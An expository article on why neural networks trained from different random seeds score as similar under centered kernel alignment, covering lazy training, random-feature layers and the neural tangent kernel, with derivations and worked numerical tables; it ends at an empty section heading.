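# Similarity between random seeds in wide, lazily trained neural networks

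## How two training runs are compared, and what lazy training is

A neural network is a function made of many simple units, with numerical weights that set how strongly each unit responds to its input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The starting weights are usually drawn at random. A number called the seed determines the draw, so the same seed always gives the same starting weights. Changing the seed gives an independent draw from the same distribution.

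Networks trained from different seeds often perform about equally well, which raises the question of whether they also learn similar internal features. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of identical design from four seeds, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They used the term "convergent learning" for cases where such networks also learn largely the same internal features.

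Very wide networks can be trained in a way called lazy training, in which the weights inside the network hardly move from their random starting values. Two networks trained this way from different seeds are still extremely similar by the standard measures. Since training barely changes the inside of either network, it is not obvious that learning contributes to the similarity.

### A network with one hidden layer

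The simplest network that shows the effect has a single hidden layer. For an input x, which is a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image, its output is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x),

where the sum runs over N neurons. Neuron i has a list of hidden weights w_i, one for each number in the input. It multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results, which gives w_i·x. A fixed nonlinear function φ (for instance the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero) turns that sum into the neuron's activation, φ(w_i·x). The output weight a_i then sets how much the activation counts toward the output, and with which sign.

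N is the width of the layer. Every a_i and every entry of w_i starts as an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the factor 1/√N keeps the initial output at a moderate size for any N. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) uses the same scaling, and this choice will matter a good deal.

Now take two copies of this network, A from one seed and B from another, and train both on the same P examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_P, y_P). With squared error the loss is

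L = ½ Σ (f(x_μ) − y_μ)²,

with the sum over the P examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly replacing each weight θ with θ − η ∂L/∂θ, so that every weight takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The number η is the learning rate. A and B share the data, the width, φ, η and the number of steps, and only the seed differs.

Comparing the weights of A and B one by one is not useful. Neuron 7 of A and neuron 7 of B started from unrelated draws, and the numbering is arbitrary, since reordering the neurons along with their output weights leaves f unchanged. Li and colleagues instead searched for the pairing of neurons whose activations correlated best. In the first layer, some neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart in the other network, while the worst-matched ones had a best correlation of around 0.3. Li and colleagues also found groups of neurons that covered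 the same small space of activation patterns in two networks, although the individual neurons differed. A neuron-by-neuron comparison can therefore miss a similarity that belongs to the layer as a whole.

### Two kernels

The alternative is to compare inputs instead of neurons. For any two inputs x and x′, the feature kernel is the averaged product of the layer's activations:

Φ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ φ(w_i·x) φ(w_i·x′).

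It is large when both inputs strongly activate the same neurons. For P inputs, its values form a P × P table regardless of network width, so the tables of A and B can be compared entry by entry without pairing neurons.

This table matters in practice when someone reuses a trained network for another task by freezing its activations and fitting new output weights. Yang and Hu (2020) point out in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that fitting these weights is a linear problem, and that the activations affect it only through their kernel. Two layers with the same feature kernel are therefore equally good starting points for the new task, even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

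The second kernel concerns training. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs:

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ) (∂f(x′)/∂θ),

where the sum runs over every weight θ in the network. It measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on another. If gradient descent takes one small step on the single example (x′, y′), the output at x changes by about −η K(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′). When K(x, x′) is zero, learning about x′ leaves the output at x where it was.

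For the running example the NTK has two parts:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ φ(w_i·x) φ(w_i·x′) + (x·x′) (1/N) Σ a_i² φ′(w_i·x) φ′(w_i·x′),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The first part is the feature kernel again, and it comes from changes to the output weights. The second comes from changes to the hidden weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the same split to separate two kinds of model. If the hidden weights stay frozen at their random values and only the a_i train, only the first part remains. The result is a random-features model, which fits the data by recombining activations that never change. If all the weights train, both parts are present, though that alone does not mean the activations change much.

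Both kernels are averages over N neurons, which are independent random draws at the start of training. An average of many independent terms fluctuates little around its expected value, an effect called concentration.

### A score for the similarity of two networks

To compare the feature kernels of A and B with a single number, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA. The first step is to center the activations: for each neuron, subtract its mean activation over the P inputs. Write Φ̃_A and Φ̃_B for the feature kernels of the centered activations. Then

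CKA = Σ Φ̃_A(x_μ, x_ν) Φ̃_B(x_μ, x_ν) / (‖Φ̃_A‖ ‖Φ̃_B‖),

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, if one reads each table as a single long list of numbers. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when one centered table is a multiple of the other. The same cosine works for two NTK tables.

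Reordering a network's neurons, multiplying all its activations by one constant, or rotating its activations leaves its CKA with any other network unchanged. A rotation here is any change that mixes the neurons together but preserves the inner products between the activations for different inputs. For example, suppose network A has two neurons with activations (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) on four inputs. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives network B, whose neurons have activations (0.71, −0.71, 0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71). Every pair of inputs has the same inner product in both networks, so the CKA is 1, but no neuron in A correlates with any neuron in B by more than 0.71. With 64 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, a rotation that spreads each neuron evenly over all 64 new neurons reduces every such correlation to 0.125 in magnitude, and the CKA is still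 1.

Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA, which ignores rotations of the activations but still depends on the relative size of different directions. A score could also ignore every invertible linear change, including stretching some directions and squeezing others, because the next layer's weights could undo it. But they proved that such a score gives the same value for any two full-rank layers once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison. Wide networks usually have that many neurons, so the score would be useless for comparing them.

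In practice, the CKA score also depends on how many neurons and inputs are compared, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator. A more basic limitation is that CKA compares two tables at one moment, without considering how either network came to have its table. Kornblith and colleagues introduced the score partly to test whether networks from different seeds "learn similar representations", but a high score by itself shows only that the representations are similar, not that the networks learned them.

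### Lazy training and feature learning

Near its starting weights θ₀, any smooth model is close to a linear approximation,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the list of the output's derivatives with respect to all the weights. The approximation is linear in the weights only; as a function of the input x it can be as curved as the original network. Gradient descent on the true network and gradient descent on the approximation begin along nearly the same path, simply because the weights have not gone anywhere yet. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, reserve the term lazy training for the less expected case in which the two paths stay close until training stops. The gradients ∇f then remain almost constant, and since the NTK consists of products of those gradients, it hardly changes either.

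Despite the name, a lazily trained network may fit its training data perfectly. Training is lazy when the loss falls a long way while the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights barely change. This can happen because small changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output.

Chizat and colleagues argue that laziness comes from the scale of a model's output rather than from width itself. If any model's output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large constant α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the same labels, and the linear approximation holds over that short distance. The factor 1/√N in the running example is a choice of scale of this kind. If it were 1/N, with the learning rate adjusted to match, the network would not become lazy at any width.

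Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, turn this choice into a dial. They divide the output by an additional factor γ, the output scale:

f(x) = (1/(γ√N)) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x),

and multiply the learning rate by γ², so that the loss starts falling at a speed that does not depend on γ. The running example has γ = 1. What matters is the size of γ relative to √N. If γ stays fixed while N grows, training becomes lazy. If γ grows in proportion to √N, the hidden layer goes on changing during training at any width. Width and laziness are therefore separate settings, and an experimenter can build a narrow network that trains lazily or a very wide one that does not.

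The opposite of lazy training is feature learning, also called the rich regime, in which the hidden layer's kernels change during training by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows. Yang and Hu prove that, in the family of scalings they study, the activations of the last hidden layer keep changing in the wide limit exactly when the feature kernel does, at least when φ is tanh or a smooth version of the rectifier. This rules out the possibility that the activations change a great deal, say by rotating, while the feature kernel stays the same, which a definition based on kernels would miss. They also prove that every scaling in the family that trains stably, and trains at all, leads in the limit to either feature learning or training with a fixed kernel, never both. At finite width the distinction is one of degree, because every real network's kernel changes at least slightly.

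### Where the similarity could come from

If the CKA between A and B is close to 1 after training, one possible reason is averaging. Each entry of a feature kernel is a mean over N neurons. If those neurons are still close to independent random draws, a large N pushes the means in A and B toward the same expected value. A and B would then agree as two large opinion polls of the same population do, and the labels would contribute nothing to the agreement.

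The shared inputs and architecture could also be responsible. Two nearly identical photographs tend to produce nearly identical activations in almost any network, especially in the early layers, so the tables of A and B share a pattern that comes from the data. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* with ResNet-18, a standard image network. They made two random networks by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight of a trained one, and compared first-layer activations on 20 images. The random pair had a CKA of 0.99, while a trained network and a version of it trained further on a similar task had a CKA of 0.95. After they subtracted the part of each table that the similarity of the raw inputs could explain, the order reversed, with 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. The sample is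 small, but the example shows that a score near 1 need not involve any learning.

The remaining possibility is that A and B really learned the same thing. Li and colleagues defined convergent learning as the development of similar features in separately trained networks. Averaging and shared inputs can also produce similarity, so the definition must also require that the runs reach the same internal structure because the data and the task lead them to it.

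The simplest check is to compute the CKA of A and B before any training. The untrained pair should score clearly lower than the trained pair if learning produces the similarity, and about as high if the cause is averaging over random neurons or the shared inputs. A second check is to train A on the correct labels and B on shuffled ones, with the same inputs for both. Similarity that comes from learning the task should then fall, but averaging and the pattern in the inputs would each give the same kernel as before.

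Neither check separates the effect of averaging from that of shared inputs, which requires varying the width. Averages over few neurons are noisy, so if averaging makes A and B agree, their kernels should become less similar as N falls, even when training stays lazy. Any similarity that remains in narrow, untrained networks is more likely to come from the inputs and the architecture.

These explanations are compatible. In the wide feature-learning networks that Bordelon and Pehlevan analyze, the kernels change in response to the task but still concentrate on values that do not depend on the seed. A high score between two such networks would reflect both learning and averaging.

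## A layer of random neurons that is never trained

Averaging is easiest to study in a random-features model, where A and B keep their initial hidden weights and train only their output weights, so the labels cannot affect the hidden activations. Any similarity between the two feature kernels must therefore come from the inputs, the function φ and the averaging over random neurons.

### The feature kernel as a random sample

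With random weights, each entry of the feature kernel is a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates an expected value by averaging random draws. Each neuron contributes one draw, and the expected value is

Φ_∞(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)],

where E stands for the average over all possible weight vectors w. It depends on the two inputs, on φ and on the distribution of the weights, but not on the seed. If one neuron's contribution has standard deviation σ, the average over N neurons has standard deviation σ/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many neurons.

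Rahimi and Recht (2007) turned this into a computing method in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. A kernel method makes its predictions from a table of similarities between training examples, which has a million rows and a million columns for a million examples. They avoided the table by giving each example a short list of random features whose products approximate the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), the features can be cos(w_i·x) and sin(w_i·x), where w_1, …, w_N are random standard Gaussian vectors. The averaged products of these features for x and x′ add up to (1/N) Σ cos(w_i·(x − x′)), whose expected value is exactly the Gaussian kernel. Rahimi and Recht chose a kernel first and then found random features to approximate it, whereas a random layer starts with the features, which approximate the kernel Φ_∞.

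Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, follow what happens when the output weights of such a layer are trained with a penalty on their size. The learned function then has the form

f(x) = Σ β_μ Φ(x, x_μ),

with one coefficient β_μ for each of the P training examples. The number of coefficients stays at P however wide the layer becomes, and as N grows both the kernel and the learned function approach fixed limits. Two wide networks with frozen hidden layers, trained on the same labels, therefore end up with nearly the same function. That does not make the features good ones. Fang and colleagues note that on image classification and many other practical problems, random features do worse than features that a network has learned.

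### One entry of the table

Suppose now that φ is the rectifier, usually called ReLU, and that the weights are standard Gaussian. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, gave the expected value in closed form. If θ is the angle between the two inputs,

Φ_∞(x, x′) = (‖x‖ ‖x′‖ / 2π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

This is one of a family that Cho and Saul named arc-cosine kernels, after the function that gives θ from the inputs' inner product. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) describes the family as the inner products that a large network with Gaussian random weights would compute. Cho and Saul's definition includes a factor of 2, so the ReLU expectation is half their kernel of order 1. Half their kernel of order 0 is (π − θ)/2π, the probability that a random ReLU neuron is active on both inputs. This probability is also the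 expected value of the averaged product of slopes in the second part of the NTK.

*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives a simple geometric derivation of the formula. The two activations depend only on the part of w in the plane of x and x′. That part points in a uniformly random direction, and its squared length has mean 2. Both activations are positive only if it lies within 90 degrees of both inputs, which leaves an arc of width π − θ. Averaging the product of the two cosines over all directions, with zero outside that arc, gives the formula.

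For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, w·x and w·x′ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and no integral over an arc is needed. The rectified version of each has mean 1/√(2π) = 0.399, so the expected entry is

0.399² = 1/(2π) = 0.159.

A rectified standard Gaussian number has mean square 1/2, so the product of two independent ones has mean square 1/4. The variance of one neuron's contribution is therefore 1/4 − 1/(4π²) = 0.225, and its standard deviation is 0.474. The entry averages the contributions of N neurons, so its mean is 0.159 and its standard deviation is 0.474/√N.

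With 100 neurons, the noise is 0.047, or about 30% of the entry. With 10,000 neurons, it is 0.0047, or about 3%. The gap between A and B is typically √2 times as large as this noise, because both entries fluctuate. On the diagonal of the table, where each input is compared with itself, the expected entry is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 1.118/√N, which is 22% of the expected entry at N = 100 and 2.2% at N = 10,000.

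Perpendicular inputs have activation lists about 71 degrees apart, since dividing 0.159 by the diagonal entry of 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.318. The angle shrinks because ReLU activations are never negative, which puts all the lists in the same corner of the activation space. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) plots this cosine against the angle between the inputs, alongside samples from a random layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons.

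### All pairs of inputs at once

The standard deviation describes a typical entry. A table for P inputs has P(P + 1)/2 distinct entries, and some of them will have unusually large errors. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent terms whose very large values are rare, covers them all. For P inputs of length 1 and a random ReLU layer, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every pair of inputs:

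|Φ(x, x′) − Φ_∞(x, x′)| ≤ √(3t/N) + 2t/N, where t = ln(P(P + 1)/δ).

Here δ is the accepted probability that some entry breaks the bound. The product P(P + 1) is twice the number of distinct entries, because each could err upward or downward. It appears in a logarithm because the chance of a large error at any one entry falls exponentially with the size of the error, so a slightly wider margin covers many more entries. The 3 is twice 3/2, the largest mean square that one neuron's contribution can have when the inputs have length 1. The term 2t/N allows for the occasional neuron with a very large activation, since ReLU has no upper limit. Rahimi and Recht's cosine features lie between −1 and 1, so a simpler inequality without this term is enough.

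For 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, t is 18.4. At N = 10,000, all 500,500 entries are then within 0.078 of their expected values. With only 10 inputs the margin would be 0.055, so a hundredfold increase in the number of inputs widens it only slightly. Width matters much more. For 1,000 inputs, the margin is 0.0075 at N = 1,000,000 but 1.11 at N = 100, which is too large to be useful because the expected entries are all at most 0.5. *For Manifold Learning, Deep Neural Networks can be Locality Sensitive Hash Functions* (2021) similarly shows that a wide random ReLU layer comes close to its kernel on every pair of training inputs at once.

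With probability at least 1 − 2δ, A and B are both within the margin of the same expected table, so they differ from each other by at most twice the margin. The input dimension d does not appear in the bound, so a layer that takes in 784 pixels needs no more neurons for this purpose than one that takes in three numbers.

Close agreement on every entry does not yet guarantee a high CKA, because CKA first centers the activations. High-dimensional inputs are often nearly perpendicular. *On the Spectrum of Random Features Maps of High Dimensional Data* (2018) expands the ReLU kernel for that case, and for inputs of length 1 with a small cosine c between them the result is

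Φ_∞ ≈ 1/(2π) + c/4 + c²/(4π).

Centering removes the constant 1/(2π), which all pairs share. Two inputs with c = 0.1 have a raw entry of 0.185, only about 0.026 more than a perpendicular pair. Without centering, a score would rate two ReLU layers as similar mostly because both have positive activations. Centering also reduces the noise, though only from 0.474/√N to about 0.341/√N when there are many nearly perpendicular inputs. The remaining noise is 0.034 at N = 100, which is larger than the 0.026 difference, and about an eighth of that difference at N = 10,000.

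### How CKA between two seeds depends on width

The expected CKA follows from counting pairs of neurons. Let s_i be the list of neuron i's centered activations on the P inputs in network A, and t_j the same list for neuron j in network B. Each entry of A's centered table is the product of two entries of s_i, averaged over neurons. The table's expected value, K, is the same for both seeds, and ‖K‖² is the sum of K's squared entries.

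In this notation, the top of the CKA formula is

(1/N²) Σ (s_i·t_j)²,

summed over every pairing of a neuron in A with a neuron in B. The two neurons in such a pair are always independent, and each term has expected value ‖K‖². So the expected value of the top is exactly ‖K‖², at any width.

The bottom of the formula contains the norm of A's own table, whose square is

(1/N²) Σ (s_i·s_j)²,

summed over all pairs of neurons within A. In N(N − 1) of these pairs the neurons are different, and each contributes ‖K‖² on average as before. In the other N pairs a neuron meets itself, and the term is the fourth power of the length of s_i. This needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the activations are jointly Gaussian, as they are when φ leaves its input unchanged, the expected value of that term is (tr K)² + 2‖K‖², where tr K is the sum of the diagonal entries. Adding everything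 up gives

E‖K_A‖² = ‖K‖² (1 + (1 + D)/N), with D = (tr K)²/‖K‖².

D is the effective dimension of the centered kernel. If the activations vary equally along k directions and not at all along others, D equals k. If a few directions carry most of the variance, D is close to the number of those few. The norm of B's table has the same expected square, and dividing the top by the bottom gives

CKA ≈ 1/(1 + (1 + D)/N).

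The pairs that match a neuron with itself therefore make each table look larger than the part it shares with the other table. Xiong and colleagues identify the same pairs as a source of bias in estimates of representational similarity. When a random layer is compared with an infinitely wide one, only the finite layer's table has this excess, and the expected score becomes the square root of the expression above.

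*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding result for neurons rescaled to have equal variance over the inputs. Its formula has D − 1 in place of D + 1. With D = 100, the formulas give these scores.

| Width | Two seeds, Gaussian neurons | Two seeds, equal-variance neurons | One seed against an infinitely wide layer |
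|---|---|---|---|
| N = D = 100 | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.705 |
| N = 10D = 1,000 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.953 |
| N = 100D = 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

Unless D is very small, the score depends almost entirely on the ratio of N to D, so whether a layer counts as wide depends on the data. Once N is well above D, the gap between the score and 1 is about (1 + D)/N, so doubling the width halves the gap. Experimenters who suspect that averaging causes the similarity between other networks can look for this pattern.

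The derivation divides one expected value by another, which only approximates the expected value of the ratio. With only two inputs, for example, every centered table is a multiple of the same 2 × 2 pattern, so any two layers that each respond differently to the two inputs have a CKA of exactly 1. D is also 1 in this case, and for N = 10 the formula gives 0.83. The error arises because part of the noise only scales the whole table, which does not affect CKA. For wide layers, the formula overstates the gap by at most about 2/N, which hardly matters when D is 50 or 100. Chun and colleagues make the same approximation and report that it predicts simulated scores accurately, often even with few neurons and few inputs.

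ReLU neurons are not Gaussian, and some vary much more over the inputs than others. The general version in Chun and colleagues' appendix allows for this by replacing 1 + D with rD − 1, where r is the mean of the neurons' squared variances divided by the square of their mean variance. For Gaussian neurons, r is 1 + 2/D, which gives 1 + D again. For ReLU neurons and many perpendicular inputs, the result is about D + 3.4, a negligible change when D is in the hundreds. The correction can matter more when the inputs vary along only a few directions, because neurons aligned with those directions then respond far more strongly than the rest.

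### Checks on the formula

Chun and colleagues tested their result on a setup equivalent to two random linear layers with different seeds. The inputs were random vectors with 300 independent Gaussian entries, and each neuron computed w·x with its own Gaussian weights. Here D = 300, and infinitely wide layers would agree perfectly. With 200 neurons in each layer, their formula gives a score of 0.40, and their simulations followed it.

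That score comes from a version of CKA that corrects for the limited number of inputs. Plain CKA on 200 inputs would be higher, about 0.62. The table for those 200 inputs has an effective dimension of about 120, not 300, and 1/(1 + 121/200) is 0.62. Chun and colleagues' appendix formula for plain CKA gives the same number. The effective dimension D cannot exceed P − 1, where P is the number of inputs, so using fewer inputs tends to raise the plain CKA between the same two layers.

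Chun and colleagues also found the effect in recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. They split the electrodes in one brain region of one animal into separate random groups and compared the groups' responses to 2,000 images. The groups sampled the same population of neurons, so their true similarity was 1 on average, but ordinary CKA was well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes. Development and experience shape cortical neurons, unlike the neurons in a random layer, but sampling affects CKA in the same way for both.

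Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, derived the drop in CKA differently. They treated the recorded neurons as random Gaussian combinations of a full population and calculated how well the main directions of variation in the sample line up with the true ones. As N falls, low-variance directions lose their alignment first and mix with one another, while high-variance directions stay aligned. In their simulations with two identical populations, the measured CKA fell below 1 as the sample shrank, in line with their theory. They sampled only one of the two populations, so the last column of the table above matches their setup.

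The account by Kang and colleagues also explains why layers of fairly modest width can have a high CKA on natural data. In several of their examples, the variance along the i-th direction falls in proportion to i^−1.2, which they chose because recordings of neurons show similar decay. On 200 inputs, such a kernel has an effective dimension D of only about 11, and two random layers of 1,000 Gaussian neurons would have an expected CKA of 0.99. If the 200 inputs were all perpendicular and equally long, D would be 199 and the expected CKA 0.83.

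The score can be high even when the inputs have no structure in common. Chun and colleagues quote a result by Murphy and colleagues (2024) for two activation tables filled with unrelated standard Gaussian numbers. With P inputs and N neurons in each table, plain CKA is about 1/(1 + P/N), which matches the formula above for D = P − 1. For 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the score is 0.99. As the width grows, both kernels approach the same trivial pattern, in which each input resembles itself and is equally unlike all the others. A version of CKA that leaves out each input's product with itself gives 0 for the same numbers. If the number of inputs grows with the width, plain CKA may never approach 1. Xiong and colleagues show that its limit can depend on whether inputs and neurons increase together or one after the other.

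### Individual neurons remain different

This agreement does not extend to individual neurons. Neuron 7 of A and neuron 7 of B, for example, have independent Gaussian weight vectors with d weights each, so the cosine between them has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784 and the cosine is typically about 0.036 in size. Making the layer wider does not change this, because it adds neurons without changing d.

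A search for the best match does better, since it can choose among all N neurons of B. The largest of N independent standard Gaussian numbers is roughly √(2 ln N), so the best cosine is roughly

√(2 ln N / d).

With d = 784 and N = 10,000, this approximation gives 0.15, slightly above the actual median of 0.14. At this width, the two feature kernels agree to within a few percent on a typical entry, but a given neuron's nearest counterpart is still almost perpendicular to it.

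The best match improves with width because a larger layer covers more of the possible directions, and covering them takes fewer neurons in low dimensions. The approximation assumes that ln N is much smaller than d. Otherwise it can exceed 1, so the medians below come from the exact distribution of the cosine.

| Input dimension d | Best match among 100 neurons | Best match among 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
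| 3 | 0.986 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 27 (a 3 × 3 patch of a color image) | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 grayscale image) | 0.09 | 0.14 |

In three dimensions, 100 random directions include one within about 10 degrees of almost any target. In 784 dimensions, reaching a typical best cosine of 0.9 would take more than 10²⁸⁰ neurons. The first layers of many image networks fall between these extremes because each neuron takes input from a small patch and so has few weights. In these layers, best-match scores can rise noticeably with width even though nothing has been learned.

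For ReLU neurons and standard Gaussian inputs, the cosine between two weight vectors is closely related to the activation correlation that Li and colleagues used for matching. The arc-cosine formula still applies when weights and inputs are swapped, so a weight cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an activation correlation of about 0.11.

Real images vary much more along some directions than others, so the number of pixels overstates how many directions matter. The correlation between two unrelated linear neurons is typically about 1/√D in size, where D is the effective dimension in the CKA formula. If the inputs vary equally along 100 directions, two random linear layers of 10,000 neurons have an expected CKA of 0.99. Neurons with the same index have correlations of around 0.1 in size, and a given neuron's best match typically has a correlation of 0.37. If the inputs vary equally along only 10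 directions, the best match rises to 0.90. A strong match between individual neurons in wide trained networks is therefore evidence of convergent learning only to the extent that it exceeds the best match between random layers of the same width on the same inputs.

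## A very wide network trained in the neural tangent kernel regime

Now suppose that A and B train all their weights. The labels can then affect the hidden activations, so if the two networks share a kernel, both could have learned it. Jacot and colleagues ruled this out for infinitely wide networks with the NTK scaling. They proved that, as the width grows, the NTK before training converges to a fixed kernel that does not depend on the seed, and that training does not change it in this limit.

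### The kernel before training

In the running example, both parts of the NTK concentrate in the same way as the feature kernel of a random layer. The squared output weights a_i² have mean 1, so for large N the NTK approaches

K_∞(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)] + (x·x′) E[φ′(w·x) φ′(w·x′)].

The argument is longer for a network with several hidden layers, because all the neurons in the second hidden layer receive the same first-layer activations. Jacot and colleagues go through the layers one at a time. Each second-layer neuron multiplies the first-layer activations by its own Gaussian weights and sums the results. For given first-layer activations, these sums are Gaussian, independent from neuron to neuron, and have the first layer's feature kernel as their covariance. If the first layer is very wide, its feature kernel is almost the same for every seed. The second-layer neurons are then independent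 draws from a known distribution, so averages over them also concentrate.

This gives a recursion that starts from S_1(x, x′) = x·x′. For each further layer, let u and v be Gaussian numbers with mean 0, variances S_ℓ(x, x) and S_ℓ(x′, x′), and covariance S_ℓ(x, x′). Then

S_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = c E[φ(u) φ(v)] and T_{ℓ+1}(x, x′) = c E[φ′(u) φ′(v)].

The constant c sets the scale of the activations and is 1 in the running example. ReLU halves the mean square of a Gaussian number, so Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, use c = 2 to keep the activations at the same size from layer to layer. S_ℓ is the NNGP kernel, the covariance of an infinitely wide network's outputs over random starting weights. The limiting NTK follows from

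K_1 = S_1 and K_{ℓ+1} = S_{ℓ+1} + K_ℓ T_{ℓ+1}.

The term S_{ℓ+1} comes from training the output weights. The product K_ℓ T_{ℓ+1} comes from training all the earlier weights, whose effect on the output is multiplied by the slopes of the activation function in the last hidden layer. Jacot and colleagues also give every neuron a trainable bias, which adds a constant to the kernel at each layer.

For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, ReLU and c = 2, the recursion gives these values.

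| Hidden layers | NNGP kernel, x with x′ | NTK, x with x′ | NTK, x with itself | Cosine from the NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 2 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.686 | 3 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 1.060 | 4 | 0.265 |

Computing these numbers requires no seed or training. They depend on φ, the depth, the variance of the starting weights and the two inputs, but not on the labels.

### Finite width and depth

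Jacot and colleagues let the widths of the layers go to infinity one after another, which leaves open how wide a real network must be. Arora and colleagues gave an explicit condition for ReLU networks with L hidden layers. If every hidden layer has at least

C (L⁶/ε⁴) ln(L/δ)

neurons, where C is an unspecified constant, then for any two inputs of length at most 1 the NTK before training is within (L + 1)ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − δ. To cover all pairs among P inputs, one divides δ by the number of pairs, which affects only the logarithm.

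The condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary. It requires 16 times the width to halve the error, whereas halving the error of an average of independent terms takes only four times as many terms. For the same total error, going from 5 to 10 hidden layers also multiplies the required width by more than 700.

Depth does make the NTK more random, however. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied ReLU networks without letting the width go to infinity first. For depth L and width N, they proved that

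E[K(x, x)²] / E[K(x, x)]² ≃ exp(5L/N),

where ≃ means equal up to constant factors. If every seed gave the same NTK, the ratio on the left would be 1. The exponential is 1.03 for 5 layers of 1,000 neurons and 148 for 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons. The unspecified constants prevent the formula from giving the exact spread in a shallow network. But if depth grows in proportion to width, the NTK remains random no matter how wide the network becomes. "Very wide" therefore has to mean wide relative to the depth.

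Hanin and Nica also calculated the average change in K(x, x) after one training step on x. Relative to K(x, x), this change is of order (L²/(Nd)) exp(5L/N), where d is the input dimension. It shrinks as 1/N at fixed depth but need not vanish in networks that are both deep and wide. Hanin and Nica suggest that such networks could learn features even in the lazy regime. They add that fully connected ReLU networks do not train stably unless L/N is fairly small, so they expect at most a weak form of feature learning in these networks.

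These results concern a single diagonal entry of the NTK. Some of its variation between seeds could come from a common factor that multiplies every entry, which would not affect the cosine between two NTKs.

The average NTK depends much less on width than its spread does. In Hanin and Nica's ReLU networks, the mean of K(x, x) is exactly the same at every width. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, proved that the diagonal entries have no finite-width corrections for ReLU. They computed the leading corrections to the other entries numerically, and these matched the statistics of sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above.

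### Why the kernel stays in place

Jacot and colleagues also prove that the NTK remains at its limit throughout training. Their proof covers smooth functions φ and any fixed training time, provided the error accumulated over that time stays bounded as the width grows. This condition holds for squared error, because the error only decreases.

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao et al., 2019) extended the result to gradient descent with a finite learning rate and to all of training. The proof has to resolve an apparent circularity, because the NTK stays constant if the weights move little, and the weights move little if the error disappears quickly, but this is only guaranteed if the NTK stays roughly constant.

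Suppose the smallest eigenvalue λ of the limiting NTK on the training inputs is positive. As long as the NTK stays close to its starting value, every training step shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor that depends on λ. The size of each step is proportional to the error, so the steps shrink geometrically and their total length is finite. In a wide enough network, that total length is too small to change the NTK much, so the error keeps shrinking throughout training. Over the whole run, the NTK changes by at most order 1/√N, and the network's outputs stay within order 1/√N of those of its linear approximation.

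The learning rate must be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting NTK on the training inputs. λ_min must also be positive, which is a mild requirement. For networks with biases, Jacot and colleagues proved that λ_min is positive for any distinct inputs of length 1 if φ is not a polynomial. Lee and colleagues also assume a smooth φ, but Arora and colleagues proved for ReLU, which is not smooth, that a sufficiently wide, fully trained network makes nearly the same predictions as a kernel method using the limiting NTK.

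These theorems apply to a fixed training set as the width increases. In experiments, Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linear approximation grew with the number of training examples and shrank with width. The loss function also matters. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, some outputs grow without limit as training continues, and narrower networks can end up far from their linear approximation.

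### Small movements that add up

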